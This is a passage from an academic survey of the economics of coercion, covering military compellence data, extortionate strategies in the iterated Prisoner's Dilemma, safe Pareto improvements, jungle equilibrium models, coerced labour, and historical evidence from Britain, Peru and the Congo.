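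Some threats are not meant to succeed. Sechser notes that Austria's leaders hoped Serbia would reject their ultimatum of July 1914, because that would give them a public justification for war.

### Military threats between states

Sechser's dataset gives some idea of how often compellence works. It contains 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened military force if it did not. The targets complied fully in 87 of them, or 41.4%. Sechser compares this with studies of deterrence that report success rates of 59% and 50%. These figures fit the belief that compellence is harder than deterrence, but successful deterrence is difficult to count because a country that did not attack may never have intended to.

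More surprisingly, stronger states did worse.

| Challenger | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

Governments choose whom to threaten and what to demand, so these figures don't show that a state would get its way more often by disarming. A weak state may make a threat only when it has an unusually good chance of success, while a strong one may demand things that no government would willingly give up. The dataset leaves out cases in which the target gives in to a hint before anyone makes an explicit threat, so it may miss some of the greatest successes of powerful states. Sechser also counts partial compliance as failure, though a state that gets half of what it demands may be very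 satisfied.

Threats succeeded more often when the challenger visibly prepared to use force. Targets complied fully in half of the 162 episodes in which the challenger mobilised troops or otherwise displayed its forces, and in only 6 of the other 48. This suggests that threats work better when they are believable, although states may also display their forces more often when they care more about winning.

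In earlier work, Sechser argued that weak states resist strong ones to build a reputation for toughness, which might deter further demands. Cebul and his co-authors think the explanation is simpler. If the target's leaders expect more demands whatever they do, they gain nothing by giving in and may as well keep what they have for as long as they can.

To test whether power weakens assurances, Cebul and colleagues surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu or Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. Some read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. All of them also read that China had agreed in 2020 to divide another island chain with Vietnam. In one version China had kept that agreement, and in the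 other it had pressed Vietnam for more.

As the theory predicts, Chinese superiority raised the credibility of China's threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered the credibility of its assurance by about 0.2. But the effect on the threat was larger, so participants were less willing to resist a powerful China. When China had a record of keeping its agreement with Vietnam, its assurance was about 0.3 points more credible, its threat was not noticeably weaker, and participants were about 13% less willing to resist.

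The experiment therefore supports the claim that power weakens assurances, but not the claim that this causes powerful states to fail. Cebul and colleagues reply that the typical participant was unsure whether China would carry out its threat, so extra power could make the threat much more believable. When everyone already believes a threat, as with many American threats, more power might only weaken the assurance. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The participants were also ordinary citizens imagining themselves as advisers, and a government facing a real war might weigh these considerations differently.

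A reputation for restraint helps a coercer get better terms. Its effect on the target is mixed, because a trustworthy coercer is less likely to hurt her but more likely to get what he demands.

### Extortion without an explicit threat

People who deal with each other repeatedly can coerce one another without stating a threat. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012), which studies a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players repeat many times. In a common version, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

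Press and Dyson found strategies that let one player fix the relation between the two average scores, whatever the other player does. An extortionate strategy ensures that

extortioner's score − 1 = χ × (other player's score − 1),

where χ is greater than 1. Each player would get 1 if both always defected, so the extortioner takes χ times as much of any improvement as the other player does.

With χ = 3, one such strategy uses only what happened in the previous round:

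- After both cooperated, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13.
- After only the other player defected, he cooperates with probability 1/2.
- After only he defected, he cooperates with probability 7/26.
- After both defected, he always defects.

If the other player always defects, both players soon defect in every round and score 1 each. If she always cooperates, he cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, so she scores about 1.91 and he scores about 3.73. Cooperating is her best response, so if she adjusts her behaviour only to raise her own score, she will help him exploit her.

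She still does better than under constant defection, just as Ben did better than he would have with a wrecked shop. But whether the extortioner coerces her depends on the starting point. If the two would otherwise have defected for ever, he has driven a very hard bargain. If they had been cooperating and scoring 3 each, he has coerced her by making refusal worse for her and then making her accept a lower score to avoid it.

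She can also fight back by cooperating less, and he then loses 3 points for each point she gives up. Press and Dyson recognised that if she understands his strategy, the game becomes an ultimatum, in which he proposes an unequal division and she decides whether to accept it. If both players use extortionate strategies, they end up with 1 point each, which is another case of clashing commitments.

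Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested these strategies in *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) by having people play against extortionate and generous computer programs. A generous program lets the other player do at least as well as itself whenever the two fall short of full cooperation. The extortionate programs outscored every human opponent, but on average they earned less than the generous ones. Many people refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner, even though this reduced their own earnings.

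This resistance may depend on whom people think they are facing. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion Can Outperform Generosity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, told participants that their opponent was a computer and let them play for much longer, and extortion earned more than generosity. People may see little point in punishing a program, or they may need many rounds to learn that resisting doesn't benefit them. Either way, people's dislike of unfairness protects them only partly against a coercer who will not change his strategy.

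### Safe Pareto improvements

If people will sometimes carry out threats, they could try to make the consequences less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer propose a way to do this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). They consider people who let representatives, such as lawyers or computer programs, act for them. By default, each person tells her representative to do as well as possible for her. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to these instructions that leaves nobody worse off than under the default. Because this holds however the representatives would have played, nobody needs to estimate how likely the negotiations are to fail.

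Suppose Ann and Ben send representatives to negotiate about the van, and Ann's representative can threaten to do damage of 14. Ann and Ben could agree beforehand that, if negotiations fail, her representative will only spray paint on Ben's door, which costs Ben 1 to clean. Ben tells his representative to treat the paint as if it were damage of 14, and Ann tells hers to treat spraying it as if it were as bad for her as carrying out the real attack. The representatives then face the same choices as before, so they should reach an agreement in the same cases and on the same terms.

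The arrangement makes failed threats less destructive. If negotiations would have failed 20% of the time, Ben's average result improves from −4 to −1.4. Ann loses nothing, and she gains a little if paint is cheaper than hiring someone to wreck a shop. But the arrangement doesn't change the terms when the representatives agree, so Ben still ends up with −1.5 in those cases.

The plan also requires Ben's representative to take a threat of paint as seriously as a threat to wreck the shop. A human lawyer would know that the paint was harmless and might bargain harder, so Ann would have reason to reject the plan. A program might follow the instruction more reliably, but Ann would have to be able to check the program.

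An arrangement meant to protect Ben could also leave him worse off. If the risk of prison would have kept Ann from threatening him at all, a harmless substitute might tempt her to start. To prevent this, Ann would have to act as if she still risked prison when deciding whether to threaten him. That is harder to ensure than a representative's behavior once the threat has been made.

Ann and Ben might also disagree about which substitute to use, since some would save her more money and others would spare him more trouble. If they couldn't agree, they would fall back on the original threat and be no worse off. The proposal is therefore most promising where both sides already expect threats, can inspect each other's representatives and have a lot to lose if negotiations fail.

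## What coercion does to total welfare

Total welfare falls when Ann wrecks Ben's shop. If Ben gives in instead, Ann gains exactly what he loses, and the van still earns them 10 in total. If every threat worked, coercion might seem to change who gets what without reducing total welfare.

### The jungle

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, imagine a society in which everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger person can take anything from a weaker one without a fight. They limit how much each person can consume, since otherwise the strongest would take everything. A jungle equilibrium is an allocation in which nobody wants anything he could take from a weaker person or from the unclaimed goods.

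Suppose Dora is stronger than Emil, who is stronger than Finn. Their village has three houses, one on a hill, one by a lake and one beside a road, and each person can live in only one. The table shows how much welfare each of them would get from each house.

| | Hill | Lake | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Emil | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Finn | 5 | 9 | 1 |

Dora takes the house on the hill. Emil wants it too but can't take it from her, so he takes the house by the lake, and Finn has to live beside the road. No other allocation is an equilibrium, because Dora would evict anyone else from the hill, and Emil would then evict Finn from the lake.

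This equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Any change that hurts nobody must leave Dora on the hill, since she likes both other houses less. Emil already has the one he prefers of the remaining two, so he must stay too, which leaves Finn where he is. The same reasoning works for any number of people and houses. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove efficiency for divisible goods, under standard assumptions about preferences. The jungle therefore has a version of the first welfare theorem for competitive markets.

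But the three villagers' total welfare is only 11. It would be 20 if Emil lived on the hill, Finn by the lake and Dora beside the road. Suppose they start there, but Dora then realizes she is strong enough to evict Emil. She does so, Emil evicts Finn, and total welfare falls from 20 to 11. Both allocations are Pareto efficient, because Dora would lose 5 if everyone moved back. So we can't condemn coercion on grounds of efficiency alone, just as we couldn't use the Pareto test to justify returning the stolen wallet.

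The total also depends on who is strong. If Emil were the strongest and Finn the next strongest, the villagers' total in the jungle would be 20. In the housing example, every efficient allocation is a jungle equilibrium for some order of strength, much as a government can reach different efficient market outcomes by first redistributing property.

Piccione and Rubinstein extend the comparison with markets by describing a chief who owns every house and wants only gold, and merchants who own gold and want only houses. In a competitive market, the richest merchant gets his favourite house, the next richest gets his favourite of those left, and so on. If the chief were weaker than all the merchants, and richer merchants were stronger than poorer ones, the jungle would allocate the houses in the same way.

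In lectures, Rubinstein presents the jungle model as the first class at a "University of the Jungle" to make his audience notice how economics teachers praise markets, not to recommend the jungle. In his view, the choice between markets and the jungle depends on what we think of the wealth or strength people start with.

### What the jungle leaves out

Nobody fights in Rubinstein's jungle model because, he argues, weaker people will give up their goods without resisting when everyone knows who is stronger. He adds that trading has costs too. Assuming that nobody fights is reasonable where strength is obvious, but not where people can bluff or misjudge each other.

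The example also assumes that nobody is afraid. Finn's welfare depends only on which house he has, not on whether Emil threw him out of a better one. If being evicted or living at a stronger neighbour's mercy is bad in itself, the true total is lower than 11.

The most important thing the example leaves out is work. Because the houses already exist, it doesn't show whether Emil would mend his roof if this might make Dora want his house. Piccione and Rubinstein do extend the model to production, but they keep their efficiency result by assuming that people have great flexibility in what they produce and how they rearrange it. Piccione accepts that production could be wasteful if the strong decided which materials to use. For example, if Dora can heat her house equally well with wood or coal, she has no reason to leave Emil the coal he needs for his forge.

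Rubinstein replies that the textbook model of exchange also ignores production, and that a jungle would encourage people to become strong, which helps a society defend itself. This is a fair defence of comparing the two models, but it doesn't show that real societies would produce as much if the strong could take whatever they liked. People who train for strength also have less time to grow food.

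### Justifying claims and trading afterwards

Most societies expect powerful people to justify what they take. Rubinstein and Yıldız (2021) add this requirement to the model in *Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle*. A person can claim something only by citing an accepted criterion, such as wealth or education, that ranks him above everyone else who wants it, including whoever has it now. If several people can justify a claim to the same thing, the strongest of them gets it.

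Such rules can prevent exchanges that would benefit everyone involved, even though they may sound like an improvement. Rubinstein and Yıldız show this with an abstract example. In a concrete version of it, four colleagues have to divide four offices and accept two criteria, seniority and exam results. In the table, 1 is the highest rank.

| | Strength | Seniority | Exam results | First choice | Second choice |
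|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 1 | 3 | 2 | Corner | Garden |
| Hugo | 2 | 1 | 4 | Garden | Corner |
| Iris | 3 | 4 | 1 | Corner | Library |
| Jonas | 4 | 2 | 3 | Corner | Attic |

Gita is the strongest and wants the corner office, but she cannot justify having it because Iris and Jonas want it too, and Jonas is more senior than she is and Iris has better exam results. Hugo can justify a claim by seniority, and he is stronger than Iris, the only other person with a justification. So Hugo gets the corner office, although he would rather have the one facing the garden. Gita gets the garden office because she is stronger than Hugo and has better exam results.

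Gita and Hugo would both like to swap, and this wouldn't affect Iris or Jonas. But after the swap Gita would again have an office she couldn't justify. Without any rules, she would have taken the corner office and Hugo the garden one, which would have suited them both.

Rubinstein and Yıldız also find cases with no equilibrium. They prove that the outcome is efficient if a society accepts only one criterion and it ranks everybody without ties, or if strength itself is an accepted criterion. Otherwise, efficiency depends on how well the order of strength fits the criteria. Roughly, if for each criterion Hugo can point to someone weaker than himself who ranks at least as high as Gita, then Hugo should be stronger than Gita. He can point to Jonas on seniority and Iris on exam results, but Gita is stronger than he is, which makes the inefficient outcome possible.

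An inefficient allocation can have a higher total than an efficient one, so efficiency is not a reason to prefer a jungle without rules. If Dora lived by the lake, Emil beside the road and Finn on the hill, the allocation would be inefficient, because Dora and Finn would both gain by swapping houses. But the three villagers would get a total of 12, compared with 11 in the efficient jungle.

Trade could raise the villagers' total if some property were safe from Dora. Emil would gain 6 by moving from the lake to the hill, and Dora would lose only 1 by taking his place, so he could pay her to swap. But in the jungle, she could take his money and keep the house.

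In *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, a Tinbergen Institute discussion paper, Houba and Luttens (2025) study what happens when the strong can take only part of what others have and everyone can trade afterwards. In their example, a weaker person starts with 4 units each of two goods, which we can call grain and oil. A stronger person can take any amounts for which four times the grain plus three times the oil is at most 16.

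If he thought only about what he wanted to consume, he would take 2 units of grain and 2⅔ of oil. This jungle allocation would be inefficient because he would still want to trade some of his oil for grain, and she would agree. Houba and Luttens conclude that people rarely start trading from the jungle allocation.

A coercer who expects to dictate the terms of trade does better by taking 1 unit of grain and all 4 units of oil. He likes that combination less than the one he would take to consume, but it leaves her with 3 units of grain and no oil, which is the worst he can do to her. He then sells her ¾ of a unit of oil for 2¼ units of grain, so he ends up with 3¼ units of each good and she ends up with ¾ of a unit of each. If she could dictate the terms instead, he would take what he wanted to consume, and after trading he would have about 2.3 units of each good and she would have about 1.7.

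The coercer thus chooses what to take partly because taking it harms the victim, just as Ann threatened Ben's shop to get a larger share of the van's profits. Both final allocations are Pareto efficient, so the efficiency test again doesn't measure how much the victim lost.

### An employer with guns

Dora can take a house without Emil's help, but an employer who wants a worker's labour needs her to make an effort. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, show that this can make coercion wasteful even if nobody ever resists. Their model has four steps:

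1. An employer meets a worker and spends money on "guns". These include armed guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes refusal worse for her.
2. He offers her a contract with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails.
3. She accepts or refuses. If she refuses, she suffers harm of g before she escapes and takes her outside option, which is worth ū. Refusing therefore gives her ū − g, where g is the amount of guns.
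4. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Her effort, a, is the probability that the work succeeds, and it costs her c(a), which rises faster and faster as a approaches 1.

The worker has no savings, so the employer cannot fine her for failing. He can set her pay by the result but not by her effort. She accepts the contract if

a·w − (1 − a)·p − c(a) ≥ ū − g,

where w is the wage after success and p is the punishment after failure. Economists call this the participation constraint. The left side is what she expects to get by accepting, and the right side is what she gets by refusing. Every extra unit of guns lowers the right side by one, so the employer can make the contract worse by one unit and she will still accept. He always uses up this room, so her welfare ends up at exactly ū − g.

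The contract also has to make her work. For her to choose effort a, the difference between her payoffs from success and failure, w + p, must equal the extra cost to her of working slightly harder. This difference is fixed for a given effort, so when the employer buys one more unit of guns, he cuts the wage by one and raises the punishment by one.

Each additional unit of guns makes the worker one unit worse off whether she succeeds or fails, but saves the employer one unit only when she succeeds. When she fails, he punishes her more harshly and gains nothing from it. If she succeeds 80% of the time, ten more units of guns make her 10 units worse off and save him 8 on average, before subtracting what he pays for the guns.

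The same arithmetic explains why coercion raises effort. Guns reduce the wage the employer pays after a success, so they are worth more to him when the worker succeeds often. A lower wage also makes each success more profitable, so he designs the contract to get more effort from her.

To prove that total welfare always falls, Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare the situation with guns to one without them. If we first take the guns away and keep effort the same, the worker gains g, the employer loses only a times g, and nobody pays for the guns, so the total rises. The employer then chooses the effort that suits him best without guns. The worker gets exactly ū whatever he chooses, so the effort that maximises his profit also maximises the sum of his profit and her welfare. This second step cannot lower the total, so the total is higher without guns than with them.

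The next table shows an invented example. A success is worth 70 to the employer, and the worker's outside option is worth 10. Effort costs her −10 ln(1 − a), and g units of guns cost him g²/20, or a quarter of that in the last column. The numbers are rounded.

| | No guns | Guns | Cheaper guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of guns | 0 | 8 | 35 |
| Chance of success | 78% | 81% | 87% |
| Wage after success | 35 | 28 | 5 |
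| Punishment after failure | 10 | 23 | 69 |
| Worker's welfare | 10 | 2 | −25 |
| Employer's profit | 27 | 30 | 41 |
| Total welfare | 37 | 32 | 16 |

Guns increase production here, and the more expensive ones raise the average value of the output, minus the worker's cost of effort, from 39.4 to 40.0. But they also raise the worker's average cost of punishment from 2.2 to 4.5, and the guns themselves cost the employer 3.3. With cheaper guns, the worker works so hard that her last bit of effort costs her more than the output it adds is worth. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that this always happens in their model if guns are cheap enough.

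The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found that slaves in the American South were highly productive, and argued that slavery may have been economically efficient. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model accounts for the high productivity, but in the model coercion lowers total welfare however productive it makes people. The model can also explain why coerced workers sometimes earn nearly as much as free ones. An employer whose workers succeed more often has to pay them more often, so their income may be high even though their lives are terrible.

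### Outside options and scarce labour

In this model, an employer buys fewer guns when his worker has a better outside option. He must pay her a higher wage after each success, so effort becomes more expensive and he settles for less of it. He then pays the wage less often, so guns save him less money. If the outside option in the example improves from 10 to 20, guns fall from 8.1 to 7.7 and the worker's welfare rises from 1.9 to 12.3. She gains slightly more than the improvement itself because she also suffers less coercion.

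A more productive employer wants more effort, so he buys more guns and makes his worker worse off. Trade in slaves therefore differs from the sale of the tool, which raised total welfare. When a slave owner sells a worker to a more productive owner, output may rise, but the new owner also uses more coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that, if output prices don't change, this trade makes the workers worse off on average and can reduce total welfare.

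The model also helps explain why historians disagree about how scarce labour affects coercion. The economist Evsey Domar argued that it encourages slavery and serfdom, because employers would otherwise have to pay high wages. Others have argued that serfdom declined in Western Europe because plagues made labour scarce. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that scarcity encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, but discourages it by improving workers' alternatives. In Western Europe after the Black Death, serfs could leave for towns that needed workers. In Eastern Europe towns were fewer and weaker, and Western buyers wanted the grain, so population losses there may have raised prices more than they improved the serfs' alternatives. This fits the spread of serfdom in the East, though Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer it as a plausible interpretation and do not test it.

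### How general the result is

The claim that coercion always lowers total welfare depends on the model's definition of coercion. Even without guns, the employer in the example punishes the worker when she fails. She accepts this because the wage makes up for it, and nobody would have harmed her for refusing the job. Guns count as coercion and the punishment doesn't, because only guns make refusing the job worse for her. In an earlier model by Michael Chwe, employers could punish workers but not worsen their outside options. Coercion in that model typically increased efficiency, because punishment can motivate someone who has no money to lose.

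Acemoglu and Wolitzky's definition is closer to what people normally object to in forced labour, and it matches the test of whether one party has made refusal worse for the other. But the two kinds of force are hard to separate in practice, because an overseer hired to stop workers from escaping can also beat them for working slowly.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that guns reduce total welfare even if they also prevent workers from escaping, which could benefit both sides by making a more productive contract possible. If a worker can run away after failing, the employer cannot punish her, so he has to motivate her with higher wages alone and may not seek much effort. The result holds as long as guns do no more harm to a worker who escapes after failing than to one who refuses at the start. Acemoglu and Wolitzky don't prove it for cases in which late escape is much more dangerous than refusal.

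Some of the waste also arises because the employer can't control the worker's effort directly. If he could, he would choose the efficient amount, and guns would transfer welfare from her to him unit for unit, so total welfare would fall only by the cost of the guns. In that respect, simple theft wastes less than forced labour. The result applies to employers who use force for their own profit and doesn't cover force used to fund something everyone needs, such as a flood wall.

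### Evidence from Britain, Peru and the Congo

Researchers would have to add up coercers' gains and their victims' losses to test the claim about total welfare directly. The best-known historical studies instead measure changes in wages, or how people live today in places where their ancestors suffered forced labour.

Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, come closest to measuring coercion itself. Until 1875, British workers who broke an employment contract committed a crime. An earlier draft, *How Green Was My Valley?* (2009), dates this rule to 1351 and lists the penalties as fines and imprisonment. Naidu and Yuchtman tested whether employers prosecuted more workers when labour was in demand. Because prosecutions might themselves affect demand for labour, they used changes in textile, iron and coal prices that came from outside the local labour market. When prices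 rose, prosecutions in those industries also rose. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model would predict this, since a higher output price makes coercion more valuable.

After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions, and they began to respond more strongly to demand for labour. This suggests that the law had kept wages down. The wage increase doesn't show how much total welfare rose, because it is partly a transfer from employers to workers. Other changes after 1875 might also have affected the counties with many prosecutions differently from the rest.

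The workers may have received something in return for the penalties. Naidu and Yuchtman argue that because workers could not easily leave, they could commit themselves to contracts with lower but steadier wages. An employer is unlikely to keep wages up in a bad year if his workers can all leave for better pay in a good one. The law therefore helped make the workers' promises credible, as courts do for promises in the sale of the tool by post. It punished workers for breaking a contract, whereas the guns in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model are used to punish them for refusing one. A worker who signed freely and valued a steady income could have been better off under the law, but one who had to sign or starve would have had little reason to welcome it.

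Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studies a much harsher system. Under the *mita*, which ran from 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government made more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. The mita applied fully on one side of a boundary and not at all on the other. Dell compares districts just inside and just outside the boundary, using a method called regression discontinuity. If nothing else changes abruptly at the boundary, a sudden difference in living standards there is probably an effect of the mita.

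The Spanish drew the boundary to take in communities that were near the mines and at high altitude, partly because they thought only highland people could survive the work. Dell therefore uses only a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic composition are similar on both sides. Records from just before the mita began show no differences there in local taxes or population.

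Household consumption is now about 25% lower in the former mita districts, and stunted growth is about 6 percentage points more common among children. The consumption estimate comes from a 2001 survey with too few households for very flexible statistical models, but it stays similar under several alternatives. The stunting estimate is more reliable because it comes from a census of schoolchildren's heights that covers about four times as many districts.

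These differences are large almost two centuries after the mita ended, but they don't measure the harm of forced labour compared with freedom, because many people on the other side of the boundary lived on haciendas, large estates with their own attached workers. The colonial government had discouraged haciendas in mita districts because it didn't want to compete with landowners for labour. Dell argues that hacienda owners outside these districts, whatever their motives, protected people from an even more exploitative state and used their political connections to get roads built. Mita districts still have poorer road connections and more subsistence farmers.

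Some of the damage came after the forced labour ended. The Peruvian government abolished communal land ownership, which was common in the mita districts, without giving peasants land titles they could enforce. Others then seized much of their land, and rebellions and banditry followed. The 25% is therefore the combined effect of the mita and the institutions it left behind. It could understate the harm of forced labour, because people in the comparison districts were often coerced too. It could also overstate the harm, because a better land policy after 1812 might have prevented part of the loss.

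Dell also reports a more direct sign of what the mita did to people at the time. In a 1689 parish census, the ratio of men to women was 22% lower in mita districts. Some of the missing men were at the mines, and others had probably died or fled. Nobody can convert this figure into a loss of welfare, however.

The Congo study, *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero 2021), has a similar design. King Leopold II of Belgium obtained the Congo Free State as his personal colony in 1885 (Lowes and Montero, VoxEU). He granted parts of it to private companies, which extracted rubber through violence and the cooperation of local chiefs. The study compares people from areas inside and outside the arbitrary borders of these concessions in the north of the country. Those from areas inside now have significantly worse education, health and wealth.

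The comparison captures everything that came with a concession, so it cannot separate the effects of forced labour from those of company rule. Lowes and Montero's survey near one former border suggests that local government is part of the explanation. Village chiefs inside the old concession provide fewer public goods, and are more likely to have inherited their position and less likely to have been elected. Companies that relied on chiefs to make people collect rubber had no reason to want chiefs who were accountable to their villages.

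The survey also found that people inside the former concession are more trusting, more cohesive and more willing to share income, so a lasting loss of trust between neighbours is unlikely to explain their poverty. They may have learned to rely on each other because they could not rely on their chiefs.

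## What happens when coercive ability grows

The effect of growing coercive ability depends partly on whose ability grows. It may grow on one side, as when Ann alone learns how to damage Ben's shop, or on both sides at once. The villagers whom the rubber companies forced to work had little means of fighting back. With weapons of their own, they might have lost less to the companies, but both sides would then have been paying for weapons. Force can also become more decisive, so that a small advantage in strength makes a bigger difference to who wins.

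### Why gains on both sides might cancel

Dafoe and colleagues argue that when both sides get better at coercion, their gains tend to cancel, whereas gains in cooperative ability add up. They compare coercers to two chess players who both train, so that neither gains much of an advantage over the other. They therefore hope that even if research on cooperation unavoidably teaches people to coerce as well, most of the harm will cancel and the benefits will remain. They find the argument most convincing for abilities that only move wealth around and destroy nothing.

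Nash's solution supports them as far as the terms of an agreement go. Ann and Ben could earn 10 by sharing a van, and Ann raised her share from 5 to 11.5 by threatening damage of 14 at a cost of 1 to herself. Suppose Ben can now make the same threat against her. If they fail to agree, each pays 1 and suffers damage of 14, so both end up at −15. Neither has an advantage, so they split the 10 equally again.

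But gaining coercive ability takes resources, just as getting better at chess takes evenings of training. Suppose Ann and Ben must each pay 2 for the means of attack before they start bargaining. The table shows what each ends up with.

| | Ben stays unarmed | Ben arms |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays unarmed | Ann 5, Ben 5 | Ann −1.5, Ben 9.5 |
| Ann arms | Ann 9.5, Ben −1.5 | Ann 3, Ben 3 |

Ann and Ben each do better by arming, whatever the other does. They therefore both arm and end up with 3 each, although they would have had 5 each if neither had armed. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Their threats cancel out, and the 4 they spent on arms is lost. Once Ann has armed, arming raises Ben's payoff from −1.5 to 3. It also makes the division equal again, but reduces the total from 8 to 6.

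Ann and Ben lose more from arming if bargaining sometimes fails. Suppose it fails one time in ten. Without weapons, each can expect 4.5. With weapons, each gets 5 in nine cases out of ten and loses 15 in the other, which averages 1 after the cost of arming. If bargaining failed more than 15% of the time when they were armed, both would be better off if they had never met.

The gains in coercive ability also have to be equal. If Ben could do damage of only 10, Ann would still get 7 of the 10 before the cost of weapons. And two neighbours, instead of one, could now threaten a third shopkeeper who had no weapons. So people who don't share in the new ability have little reason to be reassured by the argument.

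### How decisive force wastes resources

Ann and Ben could only choose whether to arm. Rivals can usually choose how much to spend as well, and each would like to spend a little more than the other. Economists study this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's spending into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies the idea to battles, election campaigns, lawsuits and even sibling rivalry. In the most common version, party 1 wins a prize worth V with probability

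x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ),

where x₁ and x₂ are what the two parties spend and r measures how decisive force is. The result can also stand for the share of the prize that party 1 receives, so the model covers rivals who never fight and simply divide things according to their strength.

When both parties spend the same amount, an extra 1% of spending raises a party's chance of winning by about r/4 percentage points. If the prize is worth 100, that is a gain of r/4. Each party therefore gains by spending more until the extra 1% costs r/4, which happens when each spends 25r. For any prize V, each spends rV/4, if r is at most 2.

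| r | Chance of winning for a party that spends twice as much | Each spends | Joint spending | Average gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 80% | 50 | 100 | 0 |

When force is more decisive (r is higher), each party has more reason to outspend the other. Both spend equally more, so each still wins half the time, and when r is 2 their combined spending equals the value of the prize. If r is above 2, under this formula each party would spend more than its even chance of winning is worth. Either party could then do better by giving up, so the formula no longer describes what they would do.

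Weapons can improve without becoming more decisive in this sense. Suppose r is 1 and a technical advance lets both parties buy twice as much force for the same money. The ratio of their forces stays the same, so they still spend 25 each and win equally often. The two sides' gains cancel completely, as Dafoe and colleagues expect, although a battle would now involve twice as much force.

If the advance helps only party 1, each party spends about 22. Party 1 wins two-thirds of the time, and its average gain rises from 25 to about 44, while party 2's falls from 25 to about 11. Waste still falls, with joint spending dropping from 50 to about 44, because an extra unit of spending adds less to either party's chance of winning when the contest is uneven.

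That saving may not survive if the two have to bargain. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, had laboratory participants bargain knowing that they would fight if they failed to agree. When participants chose their own demands, they were more likely to fight if one side was much stronger, but the balance of power made no difference when they could only accept or reject a mediator's proposal. Unequal rivals seem to have more trouble guessing what the other will demand, and a mediator can help with that.

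The ratio formula also makes disarmament look harder than it may be. Under that formula, if neither party spent anything, either could win the whole prize by spending a penny. Hirshleifer compares this with a formula in which success depends on the difference between what the two sides spend, so an unarmed party has a fair chance against a lightly armed one. Peace is easier to keep where a small amount of force achieves little. If the first unit of spending raises the chance of winning a prize of 100 by less than one percentage point, neither party will spend it, and both can remain unarmed.

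### The paradox of power

In these contests the prize has a fixed value. People more often fight over what they produce, and the resources they put into fighting can't go into production. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observes that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position, even though a richer opponent can do more of both and might be expected to get steadily richer at their expense. He explains that the poorer or smaller side has a rational motive to put relatively more into the conflict.

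In a simple version of this reasoning, one party has 100 units of effort and the other has 60. Each splits its effort between production and fighting. They pool what they produce and divide it in proportion to how hard each fights, so r is 1. The benefit of fighting a little harder depends on the size of the pool and the other party's fighting effort, not on how much effort a party started with. In equilibrium, each puts 40 units into fighting, which is two-fifths of the richer party's effort and two-thirds of the poorer party's. Together they produce 80 units, and each gets 40.

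The poor party has caught up only because the rich party has lost more. If both had just produced and kept their output, the rich party would have had 100 and the poor party 60. Compared with that outcome, the rich party has lost 60 and the poor party 20, so "improving one's position" in this paradox can mean losing less than one's opponent.

Hirshleifer adds that the richer side improves its relative position when conflict is decisive enough. Suppose r is 8 in the example. The poor party puts all of its effort into fighting and still can't match the rich party, which puts in about 68. Only 32 units of production remain, of which the rich party takes about 23 and the poor party less than 9. The gap is proportionally wider than it was at the start, and both are much poorer.

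Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran 24 experiments with 279 participants to test whether people would act on narrow self-interest, as the model assumes, or hold back from fighting so that the group earned more. Self-interest described the results far better. Participants moved some way towards cooperation, especially when they kept the same partner, and were closer to it in the sixteenth round than on average across the experiment. The results also supported the paradox.

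Durham and colleagues mention Vietnam as an example of a smaller country defeating a larger one. The example fits their model, but a single war can't show whether the smaller side won for the reason the model gives. Their participants risked only money, and people in danger of injury or death might behave differently.

People seem able to learn to cooperate even where fighting pays in the short run. In another experiment on production and appropriation, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that repeated interaction considerably reduced the effort people put into taking from each other, because some groups stopped fighting altogether. Often they stopped only after much initial conflict, and they first had to send costly signals that they wanted peace.

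### Deterrence as a reply

One objection to the cancellation argument is that losses from destruction add up rather than cancel, as they would if Ann and Ben wrecked each other's shops. Dafoe and colleagues reply that mutual growth in destructive ability will often cancel through deterrence, since neither side wants to start a fight it would suffer from. They point out that the world has not seen more destruction since the invention of nuclear weapons, because leaders with these weapons have greatly moderated their aggression against each other.

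The historical record gives deterrence some support. Only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, in 1945, against an enemy that had none. No country has used one against another since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

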